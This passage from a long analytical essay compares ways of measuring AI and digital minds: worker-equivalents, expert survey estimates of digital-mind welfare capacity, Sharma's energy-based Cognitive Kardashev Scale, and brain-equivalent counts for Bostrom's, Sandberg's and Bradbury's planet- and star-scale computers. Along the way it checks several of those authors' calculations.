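GPT-5 is much better at some jobs than others, so the same chips equal a different number of people in each. Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. If it needed 24,000 tokens for a translator's day, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal nearly 800 million translators. The same tokens equal 2.4 to 24 million programmers on METR's tasks, and no workers on a task the model can't do at any length. The estimate of 7 million is a compromise between two conversion methods, not the number of workers for any particular job.

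Adding the jobs together also requires deciding how much of each the economy needs. Beyond a certain point, another hundred million translators would be worth very little. Many jobs mix tasks that a model can do with tasks that it can't, so an employer may save hours of work without being able to replace anyone. Epoch AI warns that its figure doesn't mean OpenAI could take over 7 million people's jobs, and applies it only to tasks that AI can already perform.

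That set of tasks keeps growing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than half an hour. This suggests that a worker count now covers longer tasks than it did in 2025, although the figure doesn't measure how well Codex did the work. The worker count could even fall while AI becomes more useful, if models take on harder jobs that use more tokens per hour of human work.

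More workers wouldn't necessarily mean more digital minds. Shiller scores each kind of product on his five traits, giving virtual researchers 0.36 out of 1 and virtual friends 0.87. In his view, the systems with the greatest economic potential may have the weakest claim to be minds. A company could also get the work of a thousand employees from a collection of specialised programs without creating anything that has a personality or goals of its own.

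### Welfare in human-equivalents

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts how soon after the first digital mind is created all digital minds together would match the "welfare capacity" of a given number of humans. This unit depends on neither FLOP nor output. A mind's welfare capacity is its capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. It is a limit, so two minds with the same capacity can have very different levels of welfare.

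The survey defined a digital mind more strictly than Shiller does, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. It also told participants to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, although their median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would exist by then was 40%.

| Welfare capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
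|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

The medians imply thousandfold growth in the second year, then tenfold growth a year until the total reaches the equivalent of a billion humans, and fourfold a year after that. New chips couldn't arrive fast enough to explain the initial jump. Participants instead reasoned that anyone able to train the first digital mind would already own enough hardware to run a great many copies.

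A trillion is harder to reach. If each mind has the welfare capacity of one human and needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a trillion of them need 10^27 FLOP/s. That is about thirty times Shiller's moderate estimate of capacity in 2050, but only a third of his highly optimistic one. One argument in the survey is that the world may still have this much "effective compute" (hardware multiplied by the gain in software efficiency) when the first digital mind appears. Effective compute grows almost 14-fold a year on the figures that Caviola and Saad cite, which combine 4.6-fold growth in training compute with the threefold gain from algorithms.

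This argument probably counts some software progress twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already assumes the right software, so multiplying the hardware by the efficiency gained since some earlier year, and then dividing by 10^15, includes progress that is already in the estimate. Better software would raise the number of minds only if it let one mind run on less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Shiller's smaller units allow for this. With Llama-2 7B as the unit, a trillion minds would need 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or 4% of his moderate capacity.

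Even an exact number of minds wouldn't determine total welfare, since one digital mind might have the welfare capacity of many humans. A million minds with a thousand times the human capacity would have the same total capacity as a billion people. Most participants doubted that such minds would contribute much to the total in the first ten years, but some thought they could be important. One imagined that a data center full of copies of Anthropic's model Claude might share a single experience, which would count as one mind however much hardware it used.

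Several participants questioned the unit itself. Nobody knows how happy or miserable a human can get, so even the standard for comparison is uncertain. It may be impossible to compare a person's welfare with a machine's, and some philosophers would reject adding up welfare across individuals at all. Shiller avoided the unit partly because theories of welfare can disagree about the same future. A system with strong desires and few conscious experiences might count a great deal on one theory and almost not at all on another.

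The survey also excluded any system with much less welfare capacity than a typical human, to avoid disputes about huge populations of very simple minds. One participant expected minds below that threshold to appear first and to multiply so fast that their total would be comparable to humanity's within a year or two. The survey's count would exclude all of them.

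## Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale: brain-equivalents for planets, stars and galaxies

Shiller's totals for 2050 depend on how many chips the industry makes and how fast they improve. Energy sets a limit that doesn't depend on the industry. Every operation uses some energy, so a civilisation's power supply caps the operations it can sustain per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) calculates this cap in brain-equivalents for a planet, a star and a galaxy. The work is a preprint from May 2026 and does not appear to have been peer reviewed.

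### Kardashev's types and Sagan's index

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by their energy use, because he wanted to know how much power extraterrestrials could put into a radio transmitter. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II uses the output of its star, 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, stresses that Kardashev meant the scale as a practical guide for astronomers looking for signals, and that nobody should take the energy values literally. For example, the Type II value is roughly the Sun's output, but most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer.

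The gaps between the types are enormous, so the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a continuous index in 1973:

K = (log10 P − 6) ÷ 10

Here P is power in watts. Sagan set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, and each 0.1 increase in K means ten times the power. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives the average world energy supply in 2025 as 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The base-10 logarithm of that figure is 13.28, so K is 0.73.

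Sharma describes 0.73 as three-quarters of the way to Type I, which is true only on a logarithmic scale. Humanity uses 0.2% of the power of a Type I civilisation, so it would have to increase its energy use 500-fold to reach Type I. At the steady growth of 1–3% a year that *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) considers, this would take 210 to 620 years.

The definition of Type I also matters. By Kardashev's figure, humanity passed Type I long ago and now uses five times as much power. Sharma defines Type I as the energy that strikes a planet from its star and puts it at 10^16 watts. Gurses traces this definition back only to 1994. Earth receives 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so applying the definition literally would make Sharma's Type I civilisation 17 times as powerful.

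### Ten kilowatts per brain

The whole scale comes from one formula:

brain-equivalents = power × share used for computing × FLOP per joule ÷ brain estimate

Sharma assumes that the hardware performs 10^12 FLOP per joule and the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure. The table shows his results for a civilisation that uses all its power for computing.

| Civilisation | K | Power (watts) | Capacity (FLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents |
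|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 0.73 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Type I (planet) | 1.00 | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^12 |
| Type II (star) | 2.06 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Type III (galaxy) | 3.16 | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 |

Every row uses the same brain estimate, 10^16 FLOP/s, and the same efficiency, 10^12 FLOP per joule. Dividing the first by the second gives 10,000 watts per brain-equivalent, so the last column is the power column divided by 10,000.

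A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a five-hundredth of that. Sharma writes that matching it at pattern recognition takes several hundred to several thousand watts of current AI hardware. This is too low by his own numbers, because he puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would take 1 to 100 kilowatts at the efficiency he assumes.

The row for humanity is too high because its 2 × 10^13 watts are primary energy, which includes the heat of all the coal, oil and gas that people burn, while computers need electricity. Gurses estimates that delivering one unit of electricity in 2025 took 2.3 units of primary energy. At that ratio, humanity's present energy use could support about 870 million brain-equivalents rather than two billion.

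The same mix-up affects the estimate of the share of energy that already goes to computing. Sharma divides data centres' 2024 electricity use by total primary energy and gets 0.24%. Converting the electricity to primary energy first gives about 0.5%, and Gurses puts the share at 0.7% for 2025.

### Choosing 10^12 FLOP per joule

Efficiency figures vary a great deal with numerical precision and with whether they are peak values. Sharma compares several machines, and the last column below converts his figures into the power each machine would need to run one of his brain-equivalents.

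| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for 10^16 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit, sustained | 5.9 × 10^10 | 170 kilowatts |
| Value used for the scale | 10^12 | 10 kilowatts |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit, sparse peak | 4 × 10^12 | 2.5 kilowatts |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit, sparse peak | 2 × 10^13 | 500 watts |
| Nvidia R200, 4-bit, sparse peak | 2.5 × 10^13 | 400 watts |
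| Nvidia B200, 4-bit, sparse peak | 4 × 10^13 | 250 watts |

Sharma sets his value below the AI chips' peak efficiencies because real systems also spend energy on memory, networking and cooling, and their arithmetic units are often idle. The B200's peak looks wrong, because his figures make the chip five times as efficient at 8 bits as at 16. Halving the precision usually only doubles efficiency, which would put the B200 at 1.6 × 10^13 at 4 bits. The newer R200 would then be more efficient than the B200, although Sharma says it isn't clearly more efficient.

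None of this affects Sharma's value of 10^12 operations per joule, which agrees fairly well with other data. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have a peak 8-bit speed of 4 × 10^22 operations per second and use about 30 gigawatts, which gives 1.3 × 10^12 operations per joule. At 16 bits and 40% of peak, the same hardware performs about 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, so Sharma's value is perhaps three or four times too high for sustained 16-bit work.

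In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI expects data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts to support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, lasting two to nine months. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, one gigawatt for two months gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and five gigawatts for nine months give 1.2 × 10^29. Epoch AI's figures are about twice as high, a modest difference for a forecast about 2030 chips.

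### A logarithmic index and a threshold per person

Sharma also gives each civilisation an index, the logarithm of its number of brain-equivalents. He calculates it for civilisations that spend 1%, 5% and 10% of their energy on computing, since they also have to grow food and heat buildings. A second index is the logarithm of brain-equivalents per person, with the population fixed at ten billion.

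| Civilisation | Index at a 1% share | Index at a 10% share | Per-person index at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 7.30 | 8.30 | −2.70 |
| Type I | 10.00 | 11.00 | 0.00 |
| Type II | 20.58 | 21.58 | 10.58 |
| Type III | 31.60 | 32.60 | 21.60 |

At a 1% share, the index is exactly ten times Sagan's K. Each brain-equivalent requires 10^4 watts and 1% is 10^−2, so the number of brain-equivalents is the civilisation's power in watts divided by 10^6, and Sagan's scale also starts at 10^6 watts. The per-person index is always the total index minus 10, because every row assumes a population of ten billion, even for the galaxy. Neither index therefore adds information beyond K unless the share, the efficiency or the population changes.

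The zero in the per-person column means one brain-equivalent for every inhabitant, which is the threshold that interests Sharma most. He describes this as enough to give everyone a personal AI assistant that runs continuously at the speed of their own cortex. At 10 kilowatts each, assistants for ten billion people would need 10^14 watts. That is 1% of a Type I civilisation's power, but five times humanity's energy use today.

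Better hardware brings the threshold within reach much sooner than Type I would. Sharma tries three efficiencies for 2035:

| FLOP per joule | Power per brain-equivalent | Share of humanity's present power needed for one each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (2026) | 10 kilowatts | 500% |
| 10^13 | 1 kilowatt | 50% |
| 10^14 | 100 watts | 5% |
| 10^15 | 10 watts | 0.5% |

The threshold seems far too strict for personal assistants, though. A language model the size of Llama-3 405B, running at the speed Shiller assumes, needs only 81 watts at the 2026 efficiency. Running one nonstop for each of ten billion people would take 4% of humanity's present power. If people used their assistants for six hours a week, as Shiller assumes for virtual friends, the average would fall to about 0.15%, which is less than data centres already use. People could still find a model of that size inadequate, but that depends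 on the model's abilities, which brain-equivalents don't measure.

### The estimate for 2024

For actual AI computing, Sharma starts from the 415 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres used in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. He assumes that 5–30% of the computing was for AI and divides by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overhead:

4.7 × 10^10 watts × (0.05 to 0.30) ÷ 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 1.8 × 10^21 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s

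Dividing by 1.3 probably counts cooling twice, since he had already lowered the efficiency to allow for it, but the effect is small compared with the sixfold range for the AI share.

Chip sales give a similar total. An older Epoch AI table of Nvidia chips adds up to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the capacity in Epoch AI's newer database, and if its share was 60% in 2024, the chips of all makers came to about 6.5 × 10^21. Separately, Epoch AI found that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies 6.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, or 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.3 × 10^22 at 8 bits. Only the 8-bit figure falls just outside Sharma's range. The agreement isn't very impressive because the range is so wide, but the method clearly gives the right order of magnitude.

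The conversion to brains is less consistent. Dividing the lowest capacity by 10^17 FLOP/s gives about 20,000 brain-equivalents, and dividing the highest by 10^15 gives 11 million. With the central brain estimate, the range is 180,000 to 1.1 million. Yet Sharma later lists among his robust conclusions that Earth "already supplies tens of millions" of brain-equivalents. The only figure in his tables that fits is 2 × 10^7, for a hypothetical case in which computing gets a 1% share of energy, four times its present share, and all of it is used for AI.

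The phrase could be true of the chips sold by the end of 2025 if a brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s. With his own estimate of 10^16, those chips equal 4 million brains at 8-bit precision. The conclusion isn't robust because it holds only at the low end of the range of estimates for the brain.

His projection for 2030 has a similar problem. He expects 10 to 100 million brain-equivalents, with data centres drawing 1.1 × 10^11 watts. But his formula gives only 1.7 to 5 million at the central brain estimate, even if AI's share rises to 20–60%. Reaching his figures would require better chips or a lower brain estimate. The formula's range for 2030 is also out of date, because the 33 million H100 equivalents sold by mid-2026 come to 3.3 million brains at 16 bits, which is already within that range.

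### Which inputs carry the uncertainty

Sharma puts the combined uncertainty of his counts at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. This range includes uncertainty in the brain estimate and in AI's share of computing, but not in the two inputs that could change most in the long run.

| Input | Value used | Range he considers | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of power used for computing | 1–10%, or all of it | 0.1–50% | 500-fold |
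| FLOP per joule | 10^12 | up to 10^15 | 1,000-fold |
| Brain estimate | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^15 to 10^17 | 100-fold |
| AI's share of computing in 2024 | not in the planetary tables | 5–30% | sixfold |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.3 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.4-fold |
| Population | 10 billion | 8.1–9.7 billion | 1.2-fold |

Sharma's preprint first gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, but he raises the top to 10^18 when he discusses sensitivity. Both ranges omit the lower half of Carlsmith's plausible range. If the brain's figure were 10^13 FLOP/s, every brain-equivalent count in the scale would rise a thousandfold, and Earth's present power could support two trillion brains.

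Sharma reasonably treats the share of power that goes to computing as a political choice and doesn't try to predict it. His planetary figures therefore show how much computing a given choice would provide, and aren't estimates with an error margin. Some of his comparisons between choices are wrong, however. He writes that Earth today, with all its power going to computing, already exceeds a Type I civilisation that uses 1%. But his own tables give Earth 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s and the Type I civilisation 10^26, five times as much.

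### Energy as a limit on growth

An energy ceiling is most useful for catching forecasts that are impossible on the assumed hardware. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year from mid-2026, it would equal eight billion brains of 10^16 FLOP/s each in early 2034. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, this would take 8 × 10^13 watts, four times all the power humanity now uses. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, as Shiller assumes, the requirement would drop to 6 × 10^12 watts of electricity. Generating even that much would take about 70% of today's primary energy at the conversion rate Gurses gives. So either efficiency will have to improve faster or the growth in chips will slow, which a projection in chips or brains alone would not show.

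Sharma makes a similar check on the largest training runs. He starts from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, which is a little low, since Grok 4 had already used more in 2025. At the efficiency he assumes, such a run uses about 83 gigawatt-hours, or several days of Estonia's electricity consumption. He then projects the size of the largest runs to 2035 at three growth rates.

| Growth per year | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Energy at 10^12 FLOP per joule |
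|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2 × 10^31 | 4% of humanity's yearly energy use |
| 4.2-fold | 10^32 | 20% of humanity's yearly energy use |
| 10-fold | 3 × 10^35 | almost 500 years of humanity's energy use |

Sharma concludes that the fastest growth rate is a stress test and that the others need much more efficient hardware. He calculates that if the energy for a training run can grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2035, efficiency must improve about 100-fold for the slowest rate and 1,000-fold for the middle one. But he assumes improvements of only 10-fold and 100-fold when he calculates brain-equivalents per person for the same scenarios. With a 10-fold improvement, one training run at the slowest growth rate would use about 670 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024.

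### Stars and galaxies with the chips of 2026

Computers would almost certainly have a different efficiency by the time humanity commanded a planet's power. Efficiency growing at 40% a year increases by a factor of 500 in under 19 years, while energy use growing at 3% a year takes 210 years to increase as much. However, efficiency could not keep growing at 40% a year for that long. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule at room temperature. Gurses counts a 16-bit FLOP as at least 16 such operations, which limits conventional computing to roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Growth of 40% a year from 10^12 FLOP per joule would reach this limit in 50 years. A civilisation that took centuries to become Type I would therefore have ample time to reach whatever efficiency physics and engineering allow.

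Type II is even further off, at least 1,000 years away at 3% growth and 3,000 at 1%, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) calls projections that far ahead "more speculative". The Type II row therefore doesn't describe any particular date, because it combines a star's output with Nvidia's current chips. The rows for Types II and III illustrate how much power a star or galaxy has.

Gurses cites two other calculations for a star, which show how much the result depends on the assumed efficiency. Bradbury gave 10^42 operations per second for a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star, at 10^−16 joules per operation. Wright got about 10^47 for a sphere that surrounds a star and computes at the Landauer limit. The last two rows of the table convert these figures into FLOP/s, assuming 16 operations per FLOP. The real number is probably much higher, which would make the FLOP/s figures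 too high.

| Assumption for one star | 16-bit FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma, hardware of 2026 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Bradbury, 10^−16 joules per operation | 6 × 10^40 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Wright, Landauer limit | 6 × 10^45 | 6 × 10^29 |

Each row uses the same star, but the count rises by a factor of more than ten million. Using a star's output would take about 3 × 10^23 chips that each draw as much power as a B200. The material needed to build them and the time signals need to cross such a machine are also constraints, but the formula ignores both.

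Computing also produces heat that a planet must shed. A Type I civilisation's 10^16 watts equal about 6% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Taking that power from sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway would add little warming, but if it came from fusion, a simple heat balance suggests that the planet would warm by about 5 °C before any feedbacks. Type I power would therefore be harder to use on Earth than the table suggests, though a civilisation could put its computers in space.

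Sharma is open about most of this. He calls Type III "mostly a placeholder" and everything beyond Type I a thought experiment. He also admits that the Type II numbers are "hard to make intuitive", which undermines the unit more than his arithmetic, because he introduced brain-equivalents to make large totals intuitive. When he puts the Type II result into words, he gives each person "several billion" brain-equivalents at a 1% share and compares this to the entire human population. The figure in his table is 38 billion, nearly five times the population. Few readers would notice the difference, which suggests that the unit no longer conveys the size of the number.

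An index that leaves out the brain works better at this scale. Gurses adds an efficiency index, B, to Sagan's K. B compares the energy an operation takes with the Landauer limit at the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As with K, each tenth of a point means a factor of ten. Humanity scores 0.73 for power and −0.78 for the efficiency of its logic gates, a total of −0.05. The highest possible B at room temperature is −0.20, so better gates could gain at most a factor of about 600,000. Whole computers have more room to improve, since the El Capitan supercomputer uses as much energy for each bit of its results as 400 gate switchings. The separate scores show when two civilisations with the same total differ greatly in power and efficiency, which a single count of brains would hide.

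## Planet-sized computers and units taken from physics

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the capacity of a planet-sized computer with the computation needed to simulate every human mind that has ever existed. He argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to be able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so run many, or people like us almost certainly live in such a simulation. The comparison matters because the last claim is plausible only if these simulations take little enough computation for one civilisation to run a great many.

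Bostrom assumed that a computer with the mass of a large planet performs 10^42 operations per second. He multiplied out the cost of the minds:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second = 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations

The lower brain estimate is Moravec's, and the upper one comes from counting synapses. Bostrom's paper gives the product as 10^33 to 10^36, about fifteen times too low. He concluded that the planetary computer could run humanity's whole mental history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. With the correct product, this is true for Moravec's estimate, but the upper estimate requires about 1/67,000 of one second's capacity.

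The error doesn't affect his argument, because the computer has far more capacity than the argument requires. The table repeats the calculation for a wider range of brain estimates.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Where it comes from | Operations for all human minds | Time on the planetary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 nanoseconds |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1.5 × 10^35 | 150 nanoseconds |
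| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper figure | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 microseconds |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 1.5 × 10^41 | 0.15 seconds |
| 10^25 | simulating the cells' metabolism | 1.5 × 10^45 | 25 minutes |
| 10^43 | simulating single molecules | 1.5 × 10^63 | 50 trillion years |

Even if the brain estimate rises from 10^14 to 10^25 operations per second, the planet-sized computer still finishes the simulation in less than half an hour. A similar range of estimates shifted forecasts of when hardware will match humanity by decades or centuries. A very uncertain unit can therefore be good enough when the margin is this large, although Bostrom's argument would fail if simulating a mind required simulating every molecule.

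Bostrom's calculation covers only the simulated minds. He expected their surroundings to add little, since the computer has to fill in only as much of the world as the simulated people would notice. The calculation depends on this assumption, because Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, and a planet-sized computer that spent one operation on each atom would need several years to update the simulated planet once.

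The figure of 10^42 comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury, whose *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) described nested shells of computers around a star. At 10^−16 joules per operation, the figure that Gurses attributes to Bradbury, Bostrom's planet-mass computer would need 10^26 watts to perform 10^42 operations per second. That is about a quarter of the Sun's output. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply less than a hundred-millionth of that power.

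### Delay and wiring in a Jupiter brain

Dividing 10^42 by 10^15 gives 10^27 brain-equivalents, but this figure doesn't account for communication delays between parts of the machine. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out the physical limits on such machines and sketched three of them. Transhumanists call a computer on this scale a "Jupiter brain". Sandberg's example, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of Earth. It can't be much larger, because a solid diamond sphere would start to collapse under its own gravity at a radius of about 9,760 km.

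Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface and 0.06 seconds to cross the whole sphere. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast the parts work. Sandberg measures this with a ratio:

S = distance ÷ (signal speed × time for one step)

S is the number of steps a part could complete while a signal crosses the system. In a human brain, a nerve cell takes about a millisecond per step, and a signal travelling at around 100 metres per second takes about a millisecond to cross the brain's 10 cm, so S is about 1. The table gives S for Zeus with each of three kinds of parts, for a signal that crosses its full width.

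| System | Distance | Time for one step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Zeus, with parts as slow as neurons | 18,000 km | 1 millisecond | 60 |
| Zeus, with 1.8-gigahertz processors | 18,000 km | 0.56 nanoseconds | 100 million |
| Zeus, with picosecond switches | 18,000 km | 1 picosecond | 60 billion |

Sandberg's design uses the picosecond switches, and he gets an S of 40 billion because he uses the average distance between parts instead of the full width. Faster parts increase the number of operations per second, and so the number of brain-equivalents, but they also raise S by the same factor, because a signal takes more processor cycles to cross the machine.

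In Sandberg's Zeus, the links between nodes take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes themselves. Each node is 0.3 mm across, small enough for light to cross in a single picosecond step. It has 100 links, of which 99 go to nearby nodes and take up little room. The other goes to a distant node, typically 12,000 km away. This link is only about a tenth of a micrometre thick, but at that length its volume is 1.2 × 10^−7 cubic metres. Two nodes share each link, so there are 6 × 10^−8 cubic metres of wiring per node, compared with 2.7 × 10^−11 cubic metres for the node itself.

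More than 99.9% of Zeus is therefore cable. Sandberg puts the nodes in an outer layer 1,350 metres deep, rather like the cortex of a brain, and runs the long links through the interior. He assumes that 1% of links are long, so the wiring takes up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. If one link in 10,000 were long, the wiring would take up only 22 times as much space as the nodes.

The ratio of wiring to nodes also grows with the radius. In a sphere with a radius of about 4 km, the two would take up roughly equal space. For spheres around the size of Zeus, the number of nodes grows with the surface area, so a machine twice as wide contains eight times the material but only four times the nodes. You therefore can't work out the capacity of a planet-sized computer by scaling up a small one by mass.

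Sandberg's count for Zeus seems to contain a much larger mistake than Bostrom's. He gives 5 × 10^37 nodes and up to 10^49 operations per second. Dividing the volume of the outer layer by the volume of a node gives only 5 × 10^28 nodes, or 5 × 10^40 operations per second if each node is a single processor. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, Sandberg's figure equals up to 10^34 brains, and the recalculated figure equals 5 × 10^25. Sandberg adds that a node of this size would probably contain many processors working in parallel, which could raise the total by up to twelve orders of magnitude.

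The count also depends on how much heat Zeus can radiate. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, it can radiate only 10^10 watts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. At 5 × 10^40 operations per second, Zeus could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible, meaning that the program never throws information away. If its programs erased a bit at every operation, as ordinary software more or less does, Zeus could run about 3 × 10^17 brain-equivalents instead of 5 × 10^25.

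### One machine or 10^20 brains

Suppose one owner has 10^20 separate computers of 10^15 FLOP/s each, and another has a single machine of 10^35 FLOP/s. Both have 10^20 brain-equivalents, but they can't do the same things.

The separate computers are ideal for work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing 10^20 molecules one by one. But each piece has to fit into the memory of one computer, and adding more computers doesn't make any single piece finish sooner. The single machine can hold one enormous problem in memory and use all its processors on it. How much this helps depends on how often the processors have to wait for each other. A calculation of a billion steps takes about two years if each step needs a result from the far side of Zeus, but a thousandth of a second if everything it needs is inside one node.

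Computer engineers describe a similar limit with Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (sequential share + parallel share ÷ number of processors)

If 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, adding processors can never make it run more than 100 times faster, even with 10^20 of them. The actual speed-up would be lower, because this limit ignores the time signals take to travel.

Long connections between brains also take up room that could hold more brains. Without its long links, Zeus would have room for about 2,200 times as many nodes, so the same carbon would count as 2,200 times as many brain-equivalents. It would then be a collection of tiny computers that could exchange data only with their neighbours, yet a ranking by brain-equivalents per kilogram would always place it above the connected design.

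The delay also limits how large a mind can be. A human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds, so Sandberg estimates that one running at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 km before the delays slowed it down. A mind at that speed would fit comfortably inside Zeus, but the limit shrinks as the mind speeds up. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* makes a similar calculation for conversation. If people will wait two seconds for a reply, counted in their own time, they can be 300,000 km apart at human speed but only 300 metres if they think a million times faster.

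| Speed relative to a human | Greatest width of one mind | Greatest distance for a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 300 km |
| 1 million | 30 metres | 300 metres |
| 1 billion | 3 cm | 30 cm |

The essay gives each mind a computer the size of a coffee cup and spreads the computers over a sphere 300 metres in diameter, with room for cooling water. At 100 minds per square metre, the sphere would hold about 28 million minds, roughly the population of a large metropolitan area. A planet could hold a vast number of cities of this size, but a message from the opposite side of the planet would seem to their inhabitants to take most of a day.

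Sandberg thinks a larger mind might still be possible if it had layers. In the human brain, fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, and slower processes intervene when necessary. People feel unified despite the delays. A planet-sized mind could have many more such layers, with the highest working very slowly. That may well be right, but such a mind would be nothing like 10^25 people thinking together, so the number of brains is a poor measure of its abilities.

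The same limits mean that Bostrom's "one second" can't be taken literally. Suppose human history lasted 100,000 years. Simulating it in one second would require speeding up each mind about 3 trillion times, and by Sandberg's rule each simulated brain would have to fit within a hundredth of a millimetre. The computer has enough capacity, but it can't finish that fast. If the simulation took thirty years instead, each mind would run about 3,300 times faster than normal and each brain could spread over 9 km. This would use only a tiny fraction of the machine's capacity, so Bostrom's argument still holds with a longer schedule.

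Some researchers have tried to measure communication directly. In 1989 Merkle suggested a unit for the brain based on signal propagation. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network of data. She argued that moving information can slow down big computers even when they have plenty of arithmetic capacity, and that the brain may have the same bottleneck. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, at most about ten times the performance of supercomputers at the time.

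TEPS would show the difference between the two owners above, because the benchmark runs on a single problem and the connected machine would score higher. For the same reason, TEPS is a poor unit for world totals. Two computers on different continents could not reach the sum of their TEPS scores by working together on one problem.

### Shells around a star

Bradbury preferred shells to solid planets. In a July 1999 mailing-list message, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he argued that a single shell of computers would use about 30% of a star's energy, while nested shells might use 80–90%. The innermost shell runs hot and takes its power from starlight. Each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, and every shell is made of materials suited to its temperature.

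Bradbury put the capacity of such a brain at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the entire human population. With six billion people alive in 1999, that is 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 human brains. If the total is 10^42 operations per second, each human brain accounts for about 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17, so Bradbury seems to have used an estimate near the top of the usual range. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, the same machine equals 10^27 human brains.

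The assumed hardware makes a bigger difference. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that a matrioshka brain would have 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest. TaihuLight's peak is 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the matrioshka brain would perform about 10^36 FLOP/s. This is a million times less than Bradbury's figure, and nearly all of the gap comes from the assumed efficiency of the hardware.

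A shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, which Sandberg calls Uranos, has an average delay of 660 seconds between distant nodes. With picosecond switches, S is about 7 × 10^14. But Uranos has far more energy than Zeus and can erase 3 × 10^13 times as many bits per second.

Bigger shells are colder, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg calculates that a single shell around the Sun would erase the most bits per second at 6 degrees above absolute zero. It would be 629 light-hours from the Sun, more than a hundred times as far away as Neptune, and a signal would take 52 days to cross from one side to the other. Sandberg calls this design far too large to be practical, but any unit that only counts operations would still favor it. When a reader asked about light delay, Bradbury agreed that a larger brain thinks more slowly, and he described the returns to size as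 diminishing in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (Bradbury 1999).

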